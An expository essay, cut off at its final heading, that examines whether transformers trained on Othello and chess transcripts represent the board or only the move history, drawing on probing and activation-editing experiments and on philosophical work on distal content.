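# Do board states in models trained on game transcripts count as distal content?

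## The games, the models and the question

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on transcripts of the board game Othello, which list the moves of each game without showing or describing the board. They reported that they could work out the board position from the numbers inside the network, and that changing those numbers changed the moves it predicted. Researchers now often describe Othello-GPT as representing the board. Philosophers call what a representation is about its content, so the question is whether the content of the network's internal states is the board or only the moves it received.

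### Two games as lists of moves

Two players, Black and White, play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. In the coordinates that Li and colleagues use, the game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first. Under the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, every move must outflank the opponent. The player puts a disc on an empty square so that one or more opposing discs, in an unbroken straight line, lie between the new disc and another disc of the player's own colour. All the enclosed discs then flip, and a single move can flip discs in several directions at once. A player who has no such move forfeits the turn. The game ends when neither player can move, and whoever has more discs wins. (The Federation's diagrams mirror the layout used here, so readers who know the game may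 expect C4 where this text has C5.)

In one possible game, Black opens at C5. Black already has a disc on E5, in the same row, so the two discs enclose the white disc on D5, which turns black. White now has a single disc, on E4, and three possible replies: C4, which would flip D4; E6, which would flip E5; and C6, which would flip D5 along the diagonal. In this example, White plays C6.

| Square | At the start | After C5 | After C5, C6 |
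|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | empty | black | black |
| C6 | empty | empty | white |
| D4 | black | black | black |
| D5 | white | black | white |
| E4 | white | white | white |
| E5 | black | black | black |

A board state specifies which squares are empty and the colour of the disc on each of the others. Each column of this table would be a board state if it covered all 64 squares. The transcript of the same fragment is "C5 C6". The disc on D5 has changed colour twice, but D5 never appears in an Othello transcript because the four centre squares are full from the start and nobody can play there.

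Chess transcripts can be just as sparse. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2021) uses a notation that records each move as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches, so a game might begin e2e4 e7e5 g1f3. To tell that the third move is a knight's, a reader has to know which piece stood on g1.

Their experiment was the precursor of Othello-GPT. They trained a 12-layer transformer on up to 200,000 human games and then used the notation itself as a test. After the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, they gave the model the single square f1 and looked at which destination it predicted. A white bishop stands on f1, and it can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. A prediction of g1 would suit some other piece; a prediction of g2 would put the bishop on top of White's own pawn. With enough training games the model predicted legal destinations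 with high accuracy. (In some versions the experimenters also inserted letters for the type of piece into the training games at random, so those models received slightly more than moves.)

Toshniwal and his co-authors picked chess because the true position is always known and changes by fixed rules, unlike the situations that ordinary text describes. They also found that performance dropped when they restricted the model's access to earlier moves. Legal moves in chess depend almost entirely on the current position, and a model that receives only moves can get that position only from the whole game so far. All of this evidence concerned the model's outputs, whereas Li and colleagues examined a model's internals.

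### How Othello-GPT works

Othello-GPT has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can put a disc. The tokens are only index numbers, with A4 as the fourth and H6 as the fifty-eighth. The input does not include the colour of the disc or the fact that B4 and C4 are neighbours. Players usually alternate, but a forfeited turn has no token, so which player made the last move can depend on the position.

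The network receives a move history, the moves made so far in one game, and converts each move into a list of 512 numbers. Eight layers then revise these lists in turn. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the list for one move draw on the lists for earlier moves. A simple classifier then turns the final list into a score for each of the 60 possible next moves. The network has 25.3 million parameters, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026). They start at random values, and training adjusts them so that the move that actually came next gets a higher probability.

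The best-studied version learned from 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random. These games contain no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so training pushes the network only towards predicting legal moves.

The trained network almost always predicts a legal move. Li and colleagues checked its top prediction at every step of games it had not trained on, and 0.01% of the predictions were illegal, compared with 93.29% for the same network before training. To test whether the network had merely memorised transcripts, they trained a fresh copy on 20 million games from which they had removed every game that opens with C5, a quarter of the tree of possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, which recall of transcripts cannot explain. Li and colleagues point out that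 some of the *boards* in the test games may well have occurred in training, since different orders of moves can lead to the same position, but the network was never given boards to memorise.

The network never received the rules, and *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that the network starts without even the information that there is a board.

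### Reading and editing the inside of a network

A network's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer while processing an input. These numbers are unlabeled, so to find out whether the 512 at some layer carry information about the square D5, researchers train a probe, a small separate classifier that uses the activations to classify the square as empty or as holding one or the other player's disc. They can check the probe's answers because the rules determine the true board for any move history. Probes for Othello-GPT do very well; *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports 99.4% accuracy at the fifth layer.

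A successful probe may be picking up information that the network itself never uses. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A clever enough device might reconstruct the word from the ripples, yet nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

Researchers can address that worry with an intervention, which means editing the activations in the middle of a run to see how the output changes. In the Othello experiments, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe gave a different answer for one square, let the network finish its computation, and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions largely followed the altered board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents this result as the best-known evidence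 of its kind.

Even if the network carries the information and uses it, the information might be about the board or about the moves. Both descriptions fit everything said so far.

### What the frog's state is about

Philosophers of perception have worked on a similar problem for decades, often using a frog as the example. When something small and dark moves past a frog, a state arises in its visual system that makes it dart out its tongue. Does that state represent a fly, a moving dark speck, or the pattern on the frog's retina?

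The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) distinguishes two disputes within this question. The first is about which properties of an object a state represents. The fly and the speck are the same object, which the state might represent as a fly or as a small, dark, moving thing. The second is about which item in a causal chain the state represents. Light bounces off the fly and makes a pattern on the retina, which triggers the state. If the state is about the retinal pattern, it has proximal content, which is content about the system's own input. If it is about the thing out in the air, whether as a fly or as a speck, it has distal content, which is content about something beyond the input. The distality problem is to explain why a state represents a distant cause and not a nearer link in the same causal chain.

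The choice matters because a state's content determines when the state is mistaken. Suppose someone drags a scrap of black paper past the frog and its tongue comes out. If the frog's internal state means "fly", it is wrong, but if it means "small, dark, moving thing", it is right. If a laboratory device instead projects the same moving pattern straight onto the retina, with nothing in the air, then "small, dark, moving thing" is also wrong, and only "such-and-such a retinal pattern" is right.

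Hardly anyone doubts that human perception has distal content. People who see a chair across the room walk over and sit on it, which would be an odd response to a pattern in their own eyes. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, calls it a basic fact that perceptual representations are of external objects and not of light waves or retinal images. Explaining this fact is harder. One natural proposal is that a state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. But a frog's visual system responds to flies by responding to retinal patterns. If evolution favoured frogs whose visual systems responded to flies, it also favoured frogs whose visual systems responded to those patterns, so the proposal gives no obvious reason to say that the state represents the fly rather than the pattern. Theorists of content have offered several repairs, but they disagree about which of them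 works.

### Why transcripts are a limiting case

In Othello-GPT the move history takes the place of the retinal pattern. A state has proximal content if it is about the history and distal content if it is about the board. When a probe returns "white" for D5, the distal reading is that the disc on D5 is white. The proximal reading is that the move history is one of those that, under the rules of Othello, leave a white disc on D5. The two readings are true in exactly the same cases, although the proximal one sounds contrived.

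*MetaOthello* (2026) supplies a notation that shows why. It defines a game *g* by three things: a starting board *B*₀, an update rule *U* that takes a move and a board and gives the next board, and a validation rule *V* that takes a board and gives the set of legal moves. If the moves are *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on, the board after move *k* is

*B*ₖ = *U*(*m*ₖ, *B*ₖ₋₁)

and the legal next moves are *V*(*B*ₖ). Start from *B*₀, apply *U* once per move, and the board comes out with no remainder of doubt. In perception there is always some slack between input and object. A fly and a scrap of paper can make the same pattern on a retina, and a projector can make it with no object there. Othello has no such slack, since no move history goes with two different boards. The frog's cases of error, in which the pattern is present and the fly is missing, have no counterpart in legal play. So a perfect correlation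 between a network's state and the board, which would be impressive in a frog, does nothing by itself to favour the board over the history.

The board also depends on the rules, though. *MetaOthello* writes it as *B*(*s*, *g*), a function of the move sequence *s* and the game *g*, because the same moves under a different update rule would give a different board. Othello-GPT receives *s* but not *g*, so whatever in the network functions as *U* must have developed through training on which moves follow which.

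Transcripts are also extreme in that they contain no descriptions of the board in words, such as "White holds the corner". A language model's training text is full of statements by people who have looked at the things they write about, so if the model has a state that seems to be about Paris, that state may come from the many descriptions of Paris in the text. If a network trained on Othello transcripts has a board state, it did not learn it from anyone's description of a board.

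*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) retells a thought experiment that makes it easy to feel the answer must be yes. An unseen listener to a game of Othello starts calling out moves, nearly all of them legal, and a search of its hiding place turns up two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position. The listener is clearly keeping track of the board. But the seeds are convincing because they visibly resemble a board, and Othello-GPT's activations do not. The researcher uses a probe to sort 512 numbers into squares and discs, so a resemblance like that of the seeds cannot be taken for granted.

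Many people care about toy networks because they hope the findings extend to larger ones, but that inference needs its own argument. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, starts from the fact that many language models are text-bound. Their inputs, outputs and nearly all their training data are text, so it is hard to see at first how they could represent anything else. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, deliberately begins with well-defined systems, and he warns against conflating the question of whether language models capture the workings of language with the question of whether doing so gives them any grasp of the world. Millière and Buckner add that a model of the real world would presumably be far harder for a network to learn than a model of an 8×8 board, and that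 training may never produce one.

The question therefore has two parts. Is the state that a probe reads from Othello-GPT about the board, or only about the moves? If it is about the board, does that give any reason to think a model trained on sentences has states about the things those sentences describe?

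## Decoding the board from the model's activations

The test without C5 openings ruled out memorised transcripts as the source of Othello-GPT's legal moves, but a network could still produce legal moves without containing anything that corresponds to a board. To find out whether Othello-GPT contained anything of this kind, Li and colleagues trained probes on its activations.

### Training a probe for each square

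The researcher chooses a layer, runs the network on many games and saves the layer's 512 activations after each move. A program that follows the rules of the game computes the true board after each move and labels the activations with the state of one square, such as D5, which can be empty, black or white. The researcher then trains a separate classifier for each square to predict its label from the activations. Li and colleagues used 80% of the labelled examples for training, counted errors on the other 20%, and repeated the procedure at all eight layers.

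The simplest probe is linear. If *x* stands for the 512 activations, a linear probe computes

*p* = softmax(*Wx*)

where *W* is a table of weights with one row for each of the three possible answers. Each row gives a weighted sum of the activations, which is the score for that answer, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. A weighted sum cannot express a rule such as "black if these two activations have the same sign". Li and colleagues also tried a two-layer probe, which can:

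*p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*))

This probe is a small neural network. *W*₂ produces a set of intermediate sums, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and *W*₁ takes weighted sums of the results.

An error rate means little without a baseline. About half the squares are empty over the course of a game, so a probe that always answers "empty" is right about 53% of the time. A probe on the same network before training is a more demanding baseline, because the network's activations depend on the moves even when its weights are random, and the probe can use that information. The ranges below cover the eight layers.

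| Network | Errors of linear probes | Errors of two-layer probes |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7–28.9% | 25.4–26.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3% | 9.4–12.8% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4–23.1% | 1.7–11.3% |

Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the untrained one. Two-layer probes did far better. On the network trained on random legal games, their error rate fell from 11.3% after the first layer to 1.7% after the seventh, compared with about 26% on the untrained network.

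The championship row comes from a version of Othello-GPT trained on about 140,000 games between human players instead of 20 million random ones. Its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time, against 0.01% for the version trained on random games. The board is also harder to decode from its activations. We would expect these two results to occur together if the predictions depended on the board, but the much smaller training set could also explain each one separately.

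The errors also depended on how long a square had kept its state. Probes of moderate size did best on squares whose state had lasted for a while, and worse on squares that had just changed or had stayed the same for very long. Li and colleagues interpret this as a delay in updating the board followed by gradual forgetting, neither of which would occur in a program that applied the rules move by move.

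### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's code for the board was nonlinear in an essential way. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network, changed the labels and found that a linear probe was enough. They replaced black and white with "mine" for a disc that belongs to the player to move and "yours" for a disc that belongs to the opponent. In the short game from the first section, the two sets of labels come apart at once:

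| Position | Player to move | D5 | E5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Black | white, yours | black, mine |
| After C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours |
| After C5, C6 | Black | white, yours | black, mine |

The disc on D5 changes colour twice and is "yours" throughout. The disc on E5 stays black, and its label changes with every move.

With mine/yours coding, the accuracy of linear probes rose from 90.9% at the earliest layer that Nanda and colleagues tested to 99.6% at the best one. In their own measurements, linear probes for black and white got no higher than 75% on the same network. (Li and colleagues' lowest error rate for such probes works out at just under 80% accuracy.) As another baseline, they gave every square the state it most often has at that point in a game, which was right 61.8% of the time. (They also report about 35% for linear probes on an untrained network.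 That is lower than the score for always answering "empty", and it is hard to square with the 72% or so that follows from Li and colleagues' error rates, so the older figure is the safer yardstick.)

Some algebra shows why the labels matter. Suppose the activations contain a number *m* that is +1 if the disc on some square is mine and −1 if it is yours, and a number *t* that is +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when *m* and *t* have the same sign. A linear probe for black would need weights *a*, *b* and *c* such that *am* + *bt* + *c* is positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two ways for the disc to be black require *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, which together give *c* > 0. The two ways for it to be white require *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which together give *c* < 0. No weights satisfy all four conditions,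 so a linear probe must fail on black and white even if the activations contain everything needed to work out the colour. A two-layer probe can learn the "same sign" rule, which would explain why Li and colleagues' second probe succeeded.

Mine/yours coding also suits the task, because a network that only has to predict legal moves doesn't need to track absolute colour. If every disc on an Othello board changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same moves would be legal. Nanda and colleagues found a sign of this coding in the attention mechanism, which is made up of parallel units called heads. Some heads draw only on the moves of the player whose turn it is, and others only on the opponent's.

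They take the episode as a warning against projecting human categories onto a network. Black and white seem the obvious categories for an Othello board because people see the colors of the discs. They compare the case to a network that computes gravitational force and has a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone who probes for distance will conclude that the network represents it nonlinearly, but the quantity in Newton's law is the square of the distance.

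The best evidence is that the network encodes whether each disc belongs to the player to move or to the opponent. This is a fact about the board, just as "the door is on my left" is a fact about the door. It is equally a fact about the move history, which determines both whose turn it is and the state of every square. The mine/yours finding shows which description of the board best fits the activations, but leaves open whether they represent the board at all.

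Nanda and colleagues could also decode which discs the latest move had flipped, using linear probes that reached an F1 score of 97.1 out of 100. (The F1 score combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, so a probe cannot do well by always giving the more common answer.) The flipped discs are the difference between one board and the next. However, the network cannot compute the current board by applying the update rule *U* once per move, because a game can last 60 moves and the network has only eight layers, so it must use fewer successive steps.

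### Does the probe compute the board itself?

If the activations merely preserved the move history, a powerful enough probe could compute the board perfectly by applying the rules of Othello, even if the network had never computed it. The algebra above describes a mild case of this. When a two-layer probe classifies a disc as black, it has probably combined the disc's owner with the player to move, which the network may never have done.

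An untrained network's activations also carry information about the moves, but two-layer probes still made about 26% errors on them, so these probes cannot recover the board from just any activations that reflect the history. Training might still make the history easier to read without producing a board. The linear probe is better evidence because it can only compute weighted sums of the activations. The state of a square is not a weighted sum of the moves played, so a linear probe would struggle to get the board from a mere record of moves.

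However, part of the board is easy to decode. Outside the centre, a square is empty if and only if its name has not appeared in the transcript, so a probe for "empty" only has to detect whether the square has been named. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. Since about half the squares are empty, a good score for the whole board may depend heavily on identifying them.

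Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint on how to interpret probe scores, measures how much. He trains classifiers on simple summaries of the moves, without any access to the network, and calls their accuracy the floor. The ceiling is the best accuracy that the full input allows, which for Othello is exactly 100%. A probe's score then becomes

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

or the share of the available improvement that the probe achieves. His first summary contains only the number of the move and the position of the square, and it gives a floor of 62%. His strictest summary adds who played on each square and how long ago, which amounts to a board on which no disc ever flips. After C5 in the example game, such a board would still show a white disc on D5, which is wrong. After C6 it would be right again, by luck. Across 1,000 random games, Garg obtained these accuracies:

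| Labels | Floor from the no-flip board | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 80% | 74.5% | 89.2% |
| Mine, yours, empty | 81% | 98.6% | 98.5% |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than classifiers that ignore flips and don't use the network's activations. So 75% accuracy on the black/white board is not by itself evidence that the network tracks the board. The two-layer probe for black and white achieves 45% of the available improvement, and the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" achieves 92%.

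Garg also gave a linear probe the no-flip summary and the activations together. Compared with the summary alone, this raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "yours" but did not improve it for "black" and "white".

A board that ignores flips depends only on the moves, but which discs flip also depends on the update rule, which Othello-GPT had to learn in training. A linear probe that recovers the flips is therefore recovering something the network learned. This is the strongest reason to reject the idea that the probe does all the computation.

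The exact percentages are less certain. Garg trained his probes on about 4,700 positions per square, far fewer than in the original experiments, so better-trained probes might score higher. He also notes that a summary that estimated flips by a rule of thumb would raise the baseline. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap such estimates could close, which matters because a network might also rely on rules of thumb.

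### Squares and colours as separate parts

A linear probe for the whole board has 192 separate rows of weights, one for each combination of square and label. Nothing in the probe connects "D5 is mine" with "D5 is yours" or "E5 is mine". A board has more structure than this, because the same three labels apply to every square and the squares have fixed positions relative to one another.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* describes a probe with this organisation built in. It learns one list of numbers **r**ₛ for each square *s* and another list **f**꜀ for each label *c*. It also learns to turn the network's activations into a matrix **B** that records which label goes with which square. The score for label *c* on square *s* is

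**r**ₛᵀ **B** **f**꜀

The list for D5 is therefore the same whatever occupies D5, and the list for "mine" is the same on every square. Each square's list has 52 numbers and each label's has 2. This probe has 57.5% as many weights as the linear probe and reaches 99% accuracy, while a standard method of compressing the linear probe to about the same size reaches only 85%. A smaller, more constrained probe is less able to compute the board itself, so its success is a little more evidence against that objection.

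The probe's lists for squares also reproduce some of the board's layout. For each square, the researchers found the squares with the most similar lists, and about 60% of these were its neighbours on the board. Li and colleagues had earlier plotted the weights of their own probes and seen a rough grid. A more jumbled grid also appeared for the untrained network, so the newer work needed good controls.

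The researchers trained two control probes of the same design, one on boards with randomly coloured squares and the other on real boards with a random code in place of Othello-GPT's activations. Both were 99% accurate on their own data. The distance between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between the lists in the probe trained on Othello-GPT, compared with 24% in the random-code probe and 3% in the random-board probe. Real positions and the probe's design therefore produce some, but not all, of the layout without Othello-GPT's activations.

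This result is striking because the network's input tokens are only index numbers. The researchers claim only that the information in Othello-GPT's activations can be put in a form that separates squares from colours, not that the network itself separates them. The layout can also be explained in terms of moves. Captures run along lines, so a move on one square affects which moves are legal on nearby squares, and the transcripts reflect that. A network that learned only how moves depend on other moves might well arrange the 60 tokens in something like a grid.

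### Chess and larger language models

Othello-GPT's best results come from the version trained on random games. Karvonen (2024) reports in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* that Nanda and colleagues got poor results when they tried their methods on the version trained on human games. He suspected that this version had been trained on too few games, so he trained two networks on 16 million human chess games from Lichess. They received each game one character at a time in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The 8-layer network made legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer network 99.8%. Memorizing whole games could not explain this, because in a sample of 100 games that the model played, none still matched a game in the training data by the tenth turn.

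A chess probe classifies each square as blank or as one of 12 pieces, six types for each player. Karvonen's linear probes were right 99.1% of the time on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger, compared with about 75% on untrained networks. Since at least half of a chessboard is always blank, the scores for individual piece types are more informative. On the larger trained network, the F1 score for the opponent's bishops was 0.996, compared with 0.48 on the untrained one. The scores for the other piece types show a similar contrast.

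Two details of Karvonen's experiment limit what it adds. First, he trained one set of probes on positions after White's moves and another on positions after Black's. Within each set, "mine" always refers to the same colour, so these probes would work just as well if the networks coded pieces as black and white. Second, the notation "Nf3" gives both the piece and the square it reaches, and with rare exceptions a chess square holds whatever last arrived there, unless that piece has since left. A summary of recent arrivals might therefore predict much of the board, as the no-flip summary does in Othello, but Karvonen's baselines do not include one. His result shows that accurate board probes do not depend on random games or on Othello, but it does not show how far the networks go beyond such a summary.

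*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models: GPT-2, BART, T5, Flan-T5, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. Each was trained on Othello transcripts twice, once from scratch and once after pretraining on text. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. After training on the full championship set, the rate ranged from 3.3% to 13.7%. Predicting two moves in a row was harder, with error rates between 2.8% and 6.2% even after training on all the random games. Pretraining on text often made the results worse.

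Yuan and Søgaard distrust probes, which can pick up accidental correlations and reveal little about how a network arranges its information overall, so they compare models with one another instead. They run the same games through two models, take the final-layer activations *F*₁ and *F*₂, and look for a matrix *W* that makes *WF*₁ as close as possible to *F*₂. In the supervised version, they match activations from the same point in the same game. In the unsupervised version, they work without these matches. They train a second network to distinguish *WF*₁ from *F*₂, adjust *W* until the network no longer can, and then refine the result with a further procedure. Researchers developed this method to align the vocabularies of two languages without a dictionary.

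The paper reports accuracy of up to 99% in "unsupervised grounding" and presents this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than earlier work offered. The procedure links one model to another, rather than to a board as the word "grounding" suggests, and both models have received only moves. A good match shows that the two models have arrived at similar internal states, which is interesting given how much their designs differ, but it does not show that those states correspond to a board.

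The final layers could also be expected to match for a more ordinary reason. Each model produces its predictions from its final layer, and after training on the full set of random games, all seven models predict nearly the same thing, the legal moves. Their final layers would therefore be somewhat similar even if the models had no board state in common. Probing, the older method, gives more direct evidence of whether the board is there because it compares the activations with the actual position.

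### One set of labels, two possible contents

Even a perfect probe would not show whether the network uses the information that the probe decodes. For the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues found a reason to doubt that it does. They compared the layer at which their probes first got all 64 squares right with the layer at which the network first had the right set of legal moves. From about the thirtieth move onwards, the legal moves increasingly came first. The probes also became less accurate towards the end of the game. Most of the few remaining empty squares may be legal moves by then, so the network may be able to predict legal moves without using the whole board. Only interventions can establish how much the predictions depend on the decoded board.

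More accurate probes cannot settle whether the model represents the board (distal content) or only the move history (proximal content), because the two readings are true in exactly the same cases. A researcher who thought the network represents only move histories would label each history by what is on square D5 after those moves, according to the rules. These labels would all match labels taken from the board, so probes trained on either set with the same examples and settings would have the same weights and make the same mistakes.

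## Changing the encoded board and watching the moves

Interventions can show whether Othello-GPT uses the board state that probes decode, because the rules of Othello determine exactly how its predicted moves should change when one square changes.

### One disc changes colour

After C5 in the example game, White can play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose that an experimenter edits the activations until the probe classifies the disc on D5 as white instead of black. The network's input is still the single move C5. If its predictions depend on the encoded board, they should change as follows:

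| White's move | D5 black (actual) | D5 white (edited) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | legal | legal | D4 lies between C4 and E4 |
| E6 | legal | legal | E5 lies between E6 and E4 |
| C6 | legal | illegal | D5 no longer holds a black disc to capture |
| B5 | illegal | legal | C5 lies between B5 and D5 |
| D3 | illegal | legal | D4 lies between D3 and D5 |
| F5 | illegal | legal | E5 lies between F5 and D5 |

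The number of legal moves grows from three to five. An edit that merely disrupted the network might stop it from predicting C6, but would be unlikely to add exactly B5, D3 and F5 to its predictions.

No legal game reaches the edited board, which has three black discs and two white. A board with five discs can occur only after the first move, and every first move in Othello flips one white disc, leaving four black discs and one white.

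### Two ways to edit a square

To edit a square, Li and colleagues reversed the procedure for training a probe. They kept the probe's weights fixed and adjusted the activations until its answer matched the board they wanted:

*x*′ = *x* − *α* ∂*L*(*p*(*x*), *B*′)/∂*x*

Here *x* is the list of 512 activations, *p*(*x*) is the probe's answer, and *B*′ is the target board, which differs from the real one in a single square. The loss *L* is high when the probe gives the target a low probability. The derivative measures how *L* changes when each activation rises slightly, so the formula moves every activation a small step in the direction that lowers *L*, with *α* setting the step size. Several steps change the probe's answer.

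Li and colleagues edited only the activations for the latest move, which the network uses to predict the next one. The activations for earlier moves still carried information about the real board, and attention in the next layer could copy it back. In one case they changed the colour of a disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but after the sixth the probe gave the original colour again. They therefore repeated the edit after every remaining layer, and in the C4 case the later layers eventually stopped reversing it.

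The edits worked best when they started after the fourth of the eight layers. The earliest layers don't yet encode the board reliably, and edits confined to the last layers changed the probe's output but left too little computation for the predictions to change accordingly.

Once Nanda and colleagues had found that a linear probe could read the board in mine/yours coding, they could replace the gradient steps with one addition:

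*x*′ = *x* + *α* **p**

The vector **p** is the probe's row of weights for the desired label on the chosen square. White is to move in the example, so the black disc on D5 is "yours", and the experimenter adds the vector for "D5 is mine". The probe's score for that label is the weighted sum **p** · *x*, which the addition changes to

**p** · (*x* + *α***p**) = **p** · *x* + *α*|**p**|²

The score for "mine" therefore rises by an amount that depends only on *α* and the length of **p**. Nanda and colleagues applied this edit at every layer, because editing too few layers had little effect on the predictions. They suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or that the network may partly repair its computation after a disturbance.

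### Counting the errors

Both groups measured success the same way. If the edited board allowed *N* moves, they took the network's *N* highest-scoring moves and compared them with the legal ones. The error was the number of false positives (predicted moves that are illegal) plus the number of false negatives (legal moves missing from the prediction).

For the edited D5 board, *N* is 5. If the network's top five moves were B5, C4, C6, D3 and E6, then C6 would be a false positive and F5 a false negative, for an error of 2. Without the edit, the network should rank C4, C6 and E6 highest, with two arbitrary moves completing the top five. If both arbitrary moves were illegal on the edited board, the error would be 6.

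An unedited run of this kind provides the baseline in the table below. Each figure is an average over many positions. Li and colleagues used two sets of 1,000 positions each.

| Edit | Method | Error without edit | Error with edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards | gradient steps | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards | gradient steps | 2.59 | 0.06 |
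| Change a disc's colour | vector addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | vector addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo the latest flip of a disc | vector subtraction | 1.686 | 0.486 |
| Change a disc's colour after move 30 | vector addition | 1.988 | 0.112 |

The errors come in pairs, since each illegal move among the top *N* takes the place of a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means at most 6% of the positions had any error.

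The edit that undoes a flip uses the probe for discs that the latest move turned over. In the example, C5 has just flipped D5, so subtracting the vector for "D5 was flipped" should make the network predict moves for the edited board described above. On average this removes about 71% of the errors, compared with 96% for changing the disc's colour directly. The network uses the information about flips, but editing it alone is less effective, possibly because the activations still encode the disc's new owner.

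The probing experiments left some doubt about whether the network uses the encoded board for late positions, because it often had the right legal moves before the full board could be decoded. Its predictions for these positions still change to match an edited board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves, or that it makes a simple early guess and later refines it using the board. However, editing the board at every layer is a strong intervention. It shows that the encoded board can override any other method the network has, but not how much the network relies on the board without an edit.

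In 2026, *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* reported a repeat of these experiments on 1,000 new positions, with near-zero errors even when the researchers changed several squares at once. They counted a move as predicted if the model gave it a probability above 1%. For each position, they tried every combination of ten edit strengths, so the reported errors are presumably from the best strength, and a single fixed strength might give larger errors.

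### Boards that no game reaches

If an edited board is reachable, meaning that some move history leads to it, the edit might simply make the activations resemble those the network normally has after such a history. The network could then give the predictions it learned for that history, and it might have learned them without ever working out legal moves from the positions of the discs.

That explanation fails for an unreachable board, because no training game could have contained it. The network can't reuse predictions it learned from a game that led to that board, so it must combine the encoded states of the squares. Li and colleagues therefore regarded unreachable boards as the stricter test, and the edits worked at least as well on them as on reachable boards.

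The newer experiments used a weaker check. The researchers rejected any edited board on which some discs were disconnected from the rest, and called the remaining boards legal. The edited D5 board would pass because its five discs are connected, even though no game leads to it. Since the check doesn't separate reachable boards from unreachable ones, the results don't include a separate score for unreachable boards.

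Even an unreachable board contains parts that appeared in training. If D5 is white, C5 is black and B5 is empty, White can play B5 whatever the rest of the board looks like, and that arrangement must occur in many of the 20 million training games. A network that had learned a separate rule for each short line of squares could therefore pass the test. The results show that the network doesn't just look up whole histories or whole boards, but not that it treats the 64 squares as one board.

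Li and colleagues also tested which squares mattered for a particular prediction by editing each square in turn and measuring how far the probability of the network's top move fell. For the version trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move captured several discs in a line, only the disc next to the new one had a large effect. This fits the rules, because changing a disc further along still leaves a shorter capture. When a move captured discs in two directions, changing a disc in one direction did not cancel the prediction, because the other capture still made the move legal.

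For the version trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too. Li and colleagues think this makes sense for a network that predicts expert moves, which depend on the position as a whole.

### Removing pieces in chess

Karvonen applied vector edits to his two chess networks. He first let the network choose a move, such as a pawn move from c2 to c3. He then subtracted the vector for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, left the transcript unchanged, and drew five new moves from the network's predictions. He did this for 5,000 positions and calculated how many of the new moves were legal:

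| Network | Unedited, judged without the piece | Edited, judged without the piece | Edited, judged on the real board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

The unedited networks score badly because they keep moving the piece that is supposed to be gone. The edit more than doubles their scores, but high scores are easier to get here than in the Othello experiments. Most legal moves in a chess position remain legal when another piece is removed, so a network that only stopped moving the pawn on c2 would do well even if it still treated c2 as occupied.

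The last column helps to separate these possibilities. The 16-layer network's moves were legal 92.0% of the time without the piece and 85.4% with it, so at least 6.6% of them were legal only without the piece, as when a queen moves onto the vacated square. For the 8-layer network the figure is at least 8.6%. In these cases the edit did more than stop the network from moving the piece.

The edits also had side effects. In an example from Karvonen, erasing the pawn on c2 made the other pawns less distinct to the probe. When he edited only one layer of the 8-layer network, the success rate was 85.5% at the fifth layer but 42.5% at the eighth, hardly better than no edit. As in Othello, the edit works only if enough layers remain to process it. Choosing the best edit strength for each move, instead of using one strength for all moves, raised the success rate to about 98%.

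### Where chess edits fail

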